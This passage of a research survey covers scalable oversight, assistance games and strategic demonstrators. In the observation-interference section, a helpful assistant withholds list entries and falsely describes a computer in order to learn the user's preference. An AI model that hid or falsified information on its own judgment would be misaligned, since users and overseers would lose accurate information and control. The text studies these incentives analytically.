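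Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make the belief model more realistic. People are unlikely to assign a probability to every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré describe a belief as a list of features and how strongly the person thinks each one is present. In their example, evaluators praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the designers had known what the evaluators believed, the designers could have treated the praise as feedback for grasping.

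In this model, the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about what she might be shown vary enough to separate every possible combination of features. Ana's quiet and noisy days did this for clean and messy kitchens. Designers don't need to know exactly which features she uses. If she thinks about tidiness, Ben's model can use a clear floor and an empty sink instead, as long as a weighted sum of the two matches her idea of tidiness, both in what happened and in what she believes. Lang and Forré suggest adapting large pretrained AI models for this purpose, but they haven't tested this.

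### When a helpful assistant hides information

A person with a limited view may also have to act on what she sees, instead of just judging it. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study an assistance game in which each player may see different parts of the world. As before, they share a reward function that only the human knows. The new part is a rule

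O(o^H, o^A | s′, a^H, a^A),

which gives the probability that the human sees o^H and the assistant sees o^A after their actions lead to state s′. Each player can now have a private history, so finding an optimal pair of policies is as hard as solving a general decentralised POMDP.

An optimal assistant may have good reason to reveal its errors. In one example, it tries to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, and succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she shouldn't run it. If the assistant turns on logging first, she can see whether the installation worked and run the experiment only if it did, for an average reward of 0.5.

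Even an assistant that fully shares a human's goals may sometimes do better by hiding information from her. An action is *observation-interfering* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human a more informative view. One view is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing anything else about the world, but not the reverse. For example, a full list is more informative than the same list with some entries removed. Emmons and colleagues distinguish interference from deception because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still assign accurate probabilities to what she can't see, though she may be less certain.

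They identify three reasons for an assistant to interfere, one of which is to share what it knows. Suppose four versions of CUDA are available, but only one works with the human's other software. She can see the list of versions, while the assistant knows which one will work but can communicate only by removing entries from the list. If it removes nothing, she picks the right version a quarter of the time. If it removes the three that won't work, she always picks the right one, even if she doesn't know that it removed anything.

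Removing an entry counts as interference when considered as a single action. But if the human knows the assistant's policy, she can tell from the shortened list which version works, so the policy as a whole gives her useful information. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere. Single interfering actions can still be necessary, even when the human plays optimally. They become unnecessary if the assistant has no private information or can send her unlimited messages without penalty. Real messages take time to read and can be misunderstood, so the assistant may still have an incentive to interfere in practice.

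An assistant may also interfere to learn what the human wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. Both computers use ordinary processors, so the assistant can learn only which brand she prefers from her choice. But it will later have to choose between the two types for her. If it makes one of the current computers appear to be built around graphics chips, her choice will show which type she prefers.

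Suppose getting the right brand now is worth 1 and getting the right type later is worth 10. With accurate descriptions, she gets the right brand, but the assistant has to guess the type, so the average total is 1 + 5 = 6. With the false description, she gets the right brand only half the time but always gets the right type, so the average total is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

The assistant wouldn't need to do this if the human played optimally. For example, she could choose the first computer if she prefers graphics machines and the second if she doesn't, regardless of brand. But the players would have to agree on this code, and she would have to ignore what she wants now, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible. A more natural solution is a free channel for telling the assistant what she prefers. A channel only from the assistant to her isn't enough. With free channels in both directions,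 there is always an optimal pair of policies in which she takes what she sees at face value and the assistant doesn't interfere.

The remaining reason is to compensate for irrational choices. In this example, a human has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her a manual that gives the exact values or a summary that says only which setting is better. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, these are the results:

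| | Full manual | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the right setting when it is worth 1 | 73% | 98% |
| Picks the right setting when it is worth 7 | 99.9% | 98% |
| Average reward | 3.86 | 3.93 |

The summary helps because it hides the cases where little is at stake, and the Boltzmann formula predicts many mistakes in those cases. The benefit is small and depends on β. With β = 0.1, the same human would do better with the manual, earning 2.60 instead of 2.39 with the summary. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every β there is some game in which the assistant should interfere, but the payoffs may have to be different for each β. The example also isn't evidence that people do better with shorter texts, because the formula doesn't account for length.

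A perfectly rational human would choose correctly with either text, so the assistant would have no reason to withhold the manual. A message channel wouldn't help in this example, because the manual already contains everything the assistant could tell her.

Interference can also destroy information that the human needs. The researchers measured this trade-off in a game with five products. Each has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The human sees one quality of each product, and the assistant sees the other quality of some or all of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, starting with those it considers worst, and the human chooses from the rest. The average rewards in three extreme cases follow directly from these rules:

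| Products hidden | Assistant sees all five, human is perfectly rational | Assistant sees all five, human chooses at random | Assistant sees none, human is perfectly rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 1.08 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

When the assistant and the human each know something useful, the assistant does best to hide two or three products, which removes some poor choices but leaves her enough products to use her own information. If she chooses at random, the assistant should hide four, which in effect makes the choice for her. If the assistant knows nothing that she doesn't, it should hide nothing.

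Emmons and colleagues found the same pattern between these extremes, using 30,000 simulated games for each setting. When the assistant saw two of the five qualities, hiding too many products did more harm as the human became more rational. The more qualities the assistant saw, the more products it was worth hiding. They did not test this with people, and their simulated human never considered why a product might be missing. A real user who noticed a missing product couldn't tell from its absence alone whether the assistant had hidden it for her benefit. They suggest that assistants could tell users when they interfere and let users override them.

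## When partners' objectives differ

Ana has been clumsy, biased and hard to read, but she has had no reason to mislead Ben, because she earned more when he understood her. This changes once their rewards differ. Suppose Ben salts a shared soup by averaging the amounts that three people show him. Ana wants 6 grams, and the others show him 2 and 4. If she shows him 6, he adds 4. If she shows him 12, he adds (12 + 2 + 4)/3 = 6, which is what she wants. Her best demonstration is therefore twice the amount she wants, and it depends on what the others show him.

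She can also gain by hiding a preference. Suppose Ben needs her help to lift the pot and offers her some of the ten bowls of soup it holds. She would help for two, but for a week she imitates someone with a bad back and turns down every offer below six. Ben concludes that she needs six and offers six from then on. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies this kind of imitation in games where a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) shows that a follower can always compute which false payoffs it would gain most from acting on, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Committing to a policy and learning from the response worked for Cara when she and Ana shared a reward, but this deception makes it unsafe when their rewards differ.

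People do adapt their behaviour to a system that learns from it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, gave 750 people a custom music player. Participants who were told that the system mainly relied on likes and dislikes used those buttons about 1.9 times as much as participants who were told that it mainly relied on listening time. Behaviour also differed between people who expected recommendations at the end and people who didn't. In a survey afterwards, nearly half described doing something similar on real platforms, and some said they ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many of them. These listeners were trying to get better recommendations for themselves, so the study doesn't show how far people would go in acting strategically when others stood to lose.

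### One robot and several people

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) extends the assistance game to a robot that serves several people. Each person has a private reward function, and the robot tries to maximise a combination of these functions, usually their sum. The people first demonstrate what they want, and then the robot acts. Because each person cares only about their own reward, the game is no longer fully cooperative.

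In their simplest version, the *bandit apprentice* game, each demonstration is a choice among a few options. The robot sees the choice but not how much the person enjoyed it. Suppose Ben will cook one dish for Ana, Cara and Dan, who value the dishes as follows:

| | Soup | Salad | Toast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Cara | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Dan | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.15 |

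Ben can't see these numbers, so he cooks whichever dish most people choose and breaks ties at random. If everyone names their true favourite, the three dishes tie and Ana gets 0.33 on average. If she names salad instead, salad wins and she gets 0.40. Her lie lowers the group's average total from 1.00 to 0.90.

Now suppose that each person demonstrates by making and eating a meal, so that Ana has to eat the salad she pretends to prefer.

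| Ana's demonstration | Her own meal | Ben's dish | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup (honest) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Salad | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The lie still gains her 0.07 from Ben's dish, but she loses 0.10 at her own meal, so she does better to be honest. Cara does better to lie, because she values salad and toast almost equally. If she chooses toast while the others are honest, she gets 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 instead of 0.83. Her lie also happens to lead Ben to the dish with the highest total.

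In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) work out how often people face this temptation with three voters and three options. A person gains by lying in some situations for one third of all possible sets of values when she only votes, and for one ninth when her demonstration counts as much as the robot's choice. (The earlier paper gives one ninth as the share that demonstrating removes. By the rules of the example, it removes two ninths.)

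Lying loses a demonstrator more reward when the demonstration is longer. If Ana makes eleven meals and Ben counts the dish she makes most often, the lie that loses her the least is to make salad six times, which lowers her reward by 0.60. One dish from Ben is worth at most 0.50 to her, so she can't gain by lying, whatever the others do. But a robot usually keeps working long after the demonstrations end. If Ben cooks 100 dishes by the same rule, the lie gains Ana about 6.67, and she would have to make at least 132 meals before honesty became the better choice.

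The same conflict appears when the robot learns from paths. Fickinger and colleagues consider a robot that uses maximum-entropy IRL to match the average features of everyone's paths. A strategic person can bias it just as Ana biased the salt, and their algorithm finds her best false path in polynomial time. In their grid world, she became honest when the reward from her own path counted more than 100 times as much as the reward from the robot's. In a test from the earlier paper, the same person did best by being honest alongside one companion and by misleading the robot alongside another, so an observer can't interpret her path without knowing who else was demonstrating.

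### What the voting theorems rule out

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under any voting rule with at least three possible results, somebody will sometimes have a reason to vote dishonestly, unless one voter (a dictator) decides everything. Fickinger and colleagues apply this to robots that learn from several people. When the demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does later, a deterministic method can give every person a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if one person is a dictator or there are just two possible results.

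Gibbard later extended the theorem to rules that use chance. These rules still allow Ben to pick one person at random and cook her favourite dish, so that nobody gains by lying and everyone has the same influence. But he would miss compromises. If Ana values soup, salad and toast at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Cara values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, he always cooks soup or toast, each worth 0.6 in total, although salad is worth 0.8.

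Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measure this loss for systems that learn from people's comparisons. They call a method *strategyproof* if nobody can do better by misreporting. They prove that any strategyproof method for *k* people achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case, even with unlimited data. An existing method that ignores misreporting can also do badly, ending up with almost none of the available reward because a single person exaggerated.

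These results describe the worst case. They don't imply that people will lie often, that they know enough about each other to lie well, or that every lie hurts the group, as Cara's choice of toast shows. The theorems also assume that people might have any preferences, so they may not apply if a designer can rule some out. In the salt example, everyone has one ideal amount and likes the soup less the further the salt is from it. If Ben uses the *median* of 2, 4 and 6, he adds 4 grams, and he still adds 4 if Ana shows him 12. She could move the median only by asking for less than 4, which would make the soup worse for her.

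Kleine Buening and colleagues build a method on this idea. It estimates how much weight each person gives each feature, takes the median weight for every feature, and chooses a policy cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. A person can still gain slightly by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as people make more comparisons. The policy also approaches the best one as the numbers of people and comparisons grow. However, the proof assumes the system can adjust every feature independently. Ben can adjust salt and pepper independently, but not soup, salad and toast, because cooking one dish means not cooking the others.

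Even honest choices may not reveal enough about people's preferences. In the example where salad is the best compromise, Ana honestly makes soup every time and Cara makes toast, so Ben never learns that both would be fairly happy with salad. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a robot in Ben's position can keep losing reward at a constant rate, which can't happen with one person who always picks her favourite. They propose letting each person's choice take effect only the first time she makes it. Someone who wants her rewards early then works down her list from best to worst, and the robot learns her whole ranking. It still doesn't learn how much better one dish is than the next, so it can only guarantee a limited share of the best possible total reward.

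### Separating what someone wants from how much she cares about others

People's objectives can differ without being entirely selfish. If Ana makes soup when she works with Ben, she may like soup herself or she may be making it because he does. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to tell these apart. They assume that in a group of *n* agents, agent *i* maximises

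R_i = r_i + λ_i/(n − 1) · (sum of the others' r_k).

Here r_i is the agent's *intrinsic reward*, its own reward before the others' rewards are counted, and λ_i is its *altruism level*. An agent with λ_i = 0 ignores the others' rewards, one with λ_i = 1 weights their average reward equally with its own, and one with a negative λ_i gains when their rewards fall.

Watching one group isn't enough. Suppose that with Ben in the kitchen, Ana acts as if serving soup were worth 8. She might value it at 8 and not care about him, or she might value it at 2, have λ = 1, and know that he values it at 6. An observer can find out by watching her with Cara, who values soup at 3. If Ana now acts as if soup were worth 5, then

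r + 6λ = 8 and r + 3λ = 5,

so λ = 1 and r = 2. The observer can learn Ben's and Cara's values in the same way, by watching each of them with two partners. If Ben and Cara valued soup equally and behaved alike, swapping them would reveal nothing.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version for agents that are Boltzmann-rational toward each other with a known β. If the observer sees every agent in two groups, and changing companions alters each agent's surroundings differently enough, the observer can identify the altruism levels exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. With a single group, reward shaping leaves the intrinsic rewards ambiguous even if the observer already knows every λ. They acknowledge that it is hard to check in practice whether the groups differ enough.

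Their main method first estimates each agent's policy from the demonstrations, then looks for intrinsic rewards and altruism levels under which each policy would be close to a Boltzmann-rational response to the others. The policies don't have to form an exact equilibrium, and the method treats β as unknown.

The tests used randomly generated three-player games and a small Overcooked-style kitchen where three simulated chefs worked in pairs. The table gives errors on a scale where 1 is the expected error of random guessing. Every method received the same number of demonstrations.

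| Method | Altruism, random games | Altruism, kitchen | Intrinsic rewards, kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, several groups | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| Two-stage, one group | 0.352 | 0.076 | 0.225 |
| Earlier method (MAMQL), one group | 0.855 | 0.080 | 0.330 |

Data from several groups clearly helped the two-stage method. It mattered less for a second method, which assumed an exact equilibrium. In the random games, the second method's altruism error was 0.040 with several groups and 0.059 with one. However, this method performed poorly with four players and was too slow to use in the kitchen task.

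The altruism results in the kitchen are less precise than they appear. The method allowed levels from −5 to 5, while the chefs' true levels were all between −0.25 and 0. If random guessing means picking any allowed level, an error of 0.008 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.26, which is larger than the range of true levels. The results may show only that the chefs were close to neutral.

A more practical test replaced one chef with an AI partner that used the inferred rewards and could be set to any altruism level. When the two-stage method inferred the rewards from several groups, the partner's human-designed teammate did almost as well as it did with a partner that used the true rewards. Raising the partner's altruism didn't help the teammate, and sometimes hurt it, when the rewards came from the earlier method. If a designer mistakes one chef's spite for the other chef's preferences,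 an altruistic partner will pursue the wrong goal.

The model assumes that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards, are equally altruistic toward everyone, and aren't trying to mislead the observer. If Ana knew that Ben would use her demonstrations to decide whose wishes to favour, she could exaggerate as before, and changing her partner wouldn't reveal it.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) shows that agents can take others' welfare into account without knowing their rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then uses the same predictor to estimate the others' rewards from what happens to them. In two of three games where selfish learners tend to fail, the best of these agents matched agents that saw the others' true rewards. In the third, where agents must leave some apples so that more can grow, agents that saw the true rewards earned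 the highest total. The main tests gave every agent the same reward function. When tastes differ, an agent that loves soup will count soup as a benefit to someone who hates it, much as an agent using Self Other-Modeling misjudges a partner with different abilities.

### Cooperation without a model of the partner's reward

An agent may not need any explicit estimate of what its partner wants. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect:

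| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 1 each | −1 for you, 2 for partner |
| **You defect** | 2 for you, −1 for partner | 0 each |

Cooperating always lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. In a single round, each player does best by defecting, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Each game lasted 100 rounds.

The learners were small recurrent networks that took in the history of the game. They played half of their games against another learner and half against simple partners, and were not told which kind they faced. Each simple partner had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. One training method was a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called A2C. In the other, a network learned to predict the whole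 game, and the agent used it to simulate the next 15 rounds and favoured moves with better simulated results.

Both kinds of learner came to cooperate with each other. In two control experiments, they ended up defecting:

- *No simple partners.* The learners trained only against each other, so they had no need to work out what kind of partner they were facing.
- *Known partners.* Each learner was told the habits of a simple partner, or that it was facing another learner. It no longer had to infer this from the game.

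Weis and colleagues explain these results with an account that Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues developed for agents that consider each other's learning (*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, 2024). They tested it in three steps.

1. They trained a learner only against simple partners. It learned to recognise a partner's habits during a game and switch to the best response.
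2. They froze this learner and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned *extortion*, which means rewarding the other player just enough to keep it cooperating while taking a larger share.
3. They trained two extorting agents against each other. Both became more cooperative, first within games and then across training.

Suppose Ana extorts Ben by cooperating 60% of the time after he has cooperated and never after he has defected. Each time he cooperates, he loses 1 now but gains 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average in the next round. Once he notices this, his best response is to always cooperate, which earns him about 0.2 per round and Ana 1.4. As when she held out for six bowls, he is responding correctly to habits she chose for their effect on him. If both players use such a strategy, each gains more from the other's response than they lose by cooperating, so both have a reason to cooperate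 more.

The third step was less reliable with A2C agents. They also moved toward cooperation at first, but some pairs later went back to defecting, depending on the random starting point. These results all come from one game with two moves, so it is still unclear whether the same pressure would produce cooperation in a kitchen task.

### Whether the agents infer rewards implicitly

Weis and colleagues show that agents can learn to cooperate without a separate component that models their partner's reward or learning rule. Their experiment can't show that reward inference is unnecessary in general, because the agents had no unknown rewards to infer. The payoffs were the same in every game, and the simple partners followed policies but had no reward functions. A learner had to infer its partner's policy instead.

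In other tasks, a network might infer rewards without a dedicated component. Taylor-Davies and colleagues' fruit-collecting agents seem to have picked up goal information just by learning to predict actions. To test whether a sequence model does this, researchers could give each partner a hidden preference for soup or salad and let it plan its own route. They would train the model in many kitchens but hold back some combinations of preference and layout. In the test, the model would observe a partner in one kitchen, and then the researchers would move the pot to create one of the held-back combinations.

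A model that had learned only the partner's habits would need several rounds to adjust to the new route, while one that had inferred the preference should predict it from the first step. The researchers could then alter the part of the network's memory that seemed to represent the preference. If the model began to treat a soup-lover as a salad-lover, that would be stronger evidence of implicit inference than being able to read the preference from its memory.

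To test whether the model needs to know its partner's preference, the researchers could train a second model that receives each partner's true preference as input. If the second model earned no more than the first, even after the pot moved, and the first showed no sign of having inferred the preference, then the task could be done well without reward inference. If the second model earned more, the first would be missing useful information about its partner's reward.
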